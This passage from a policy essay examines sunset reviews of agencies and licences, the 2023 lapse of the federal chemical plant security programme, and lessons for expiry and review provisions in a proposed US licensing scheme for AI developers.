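Renewal can still change an agency. By its own count, about 80% of the Texas commission's recommendations since 2001 have become law, and a renewal bill is a convenient place to put them. But the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have also used these must-pass bills to make government larger. Large AI developers could also use a licensing body's renewal bill to seek rules that burden their smaller rivals.

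### The few occupations that lost their licences

Sunset reviews have done even less to end occupational licensing. Thornton and Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a US state stopped licensing an occupation, and in four of them people soon tried to bring the licence back. Courts, not legislatures, ended two of the eight. Some of the other occupations were tiny. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths when it stopped licensing them, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers.

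Thornton and Timmons link only two of the eight repeals of licensing to sunset reviews. Both were in Colorado, which stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981 and egg candlers, who check the quality of eggs by holding them up to a light, after a review in 1994. Reviewers usually recommended keeping a licence, and when they didn't, legislatures usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, without success. Maryland's reviewers recommended the same for foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012.

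The explanation is largely political. Licensed workers would lose a lot from new competition and have associations to lobby for them, while each customer would save only a little. Licensing boards also tend to fund themselves through fees. An AI licence could attract similar defenders, since a developer that had spent years and millions of dollars learning to pass the tests might not want newcomers to skip them.

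### The lapse in chemical security

By contrast, the legal authority for a federal programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists expired on 28 July 2023. The programme had required plants with dangerous chemicals to write security plans that met 18 standards and to let inspectors check them. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate two days before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senator Rand Paul, who objected, argued that the programme duplicated others and that its costs kept new businesses out of the industry.

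Paul's objections had some basis. Auditors had found some overlap with six other federal programmes in 2021, although they had also found gaps. In the Congressional Record for 1977, a senator who wanted a general federal sunset law promised that it wouldn't let legislators sidestep difficult decisions. But the Senate sidestepped this one in 2023, when it left for recess without weighing the auditors' findings in a vote on whether to close the programme.

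The programme was still closed in September 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published *Chemical Security*. About 3,200 high-risk plants no longer had to meet the standards. The government had also stopped checking about 500,000 people with access to those plants against its terrorist watchlist, a service that had cost only about $500,000 a year. The number of active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Wider staff cuts explain at least part of that fall, since it came well after the lapse.

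The agency hadn't assessed how the lapse had affected security, and GAO couldn't review the old inspection data because the agency no longer kept it in an accessible form. An AI licensing body should have to preserve its test results if its authority expires, so that a later Congress can use them to decide whether to revive that authority.

### Controls that outlive their statute

Expiry ended the chemical programme because officials had no other law to fall back on. Export controls show that this won't always be true. The statute behind most US controls on goods with both civilian and military uses expired in 2001, and Congress didn't replace it until 2018. Until then, presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and extending it every year, so companies still needed licences. The replacement, which Lutnick cited against Anthropic, has no expiry date.

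An AI licensing scheme could leave the same problem when it expires. If Congress added a sunset clause covering the whole FRONTIER Act, the Act's ban on restricting dangerous models by other means would expire along with its emergency orders, and officials could go back to restricting models through private letters. Congress should therefore let the power to issue emergency orders expire but make the ban permanent.

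### Making a review count

The more successful state systems have permanent reviewers outside the agency. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission, professional staff in Texas evaluate an agency and report to a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public. The legislators can then promote the recommendations in their own chambers. Colorado also has a specialist office, but legislators have often ignored it. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, describes the state's early reviews as trial and error that became cost-effective as the methods improved.

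Some states specify what a review must contain. Education Commission of the States' *State Legislative Sunset Review Provisions* describes a state whose reviews must include figures on licensing, enforcement, complaints and their outcomes, and six years of spending. An AI review could be required to compare developers' waiting times, refusals and conditions, using the body's public log. ARI sensibly chose the Government Accountability Office as a reviewer, because the office works for Congress and the president can't dismiss its head. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the official who writes the rules would also review them.

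Even a good reviewer will find it hard to judge a body meant to prevent rare disasters. Colorado's office repeatedly advised against licensing funeral directors again because it saw no evidence that a board would improve oversight. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in the state, and the legislature voted the next year to restore licensing. If an AI licensing body reported nine years without a catastrophe, its supporters would credit it and its opponents would say there had never been much danger. Auditors could learn more by having independent testers re-examine a sample of the models it had approved and refused.

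Congress could also reduce the risk of an accidental lapse by requiring the auditors to report a year before the deadline. It could guarantee a vote on renewal in both chambers, as it has sometimes done for trade agreements. Supporters would still need a majority, but one senator couldn't end the programme by blocking debate. Either chamber could change its own rules to avoid the vote, though it would have to do so openly. Texas gives an abolished agency a year to wind up its work. A similar period might have been enough to move the chemical plants' terrorist checks to another programme.
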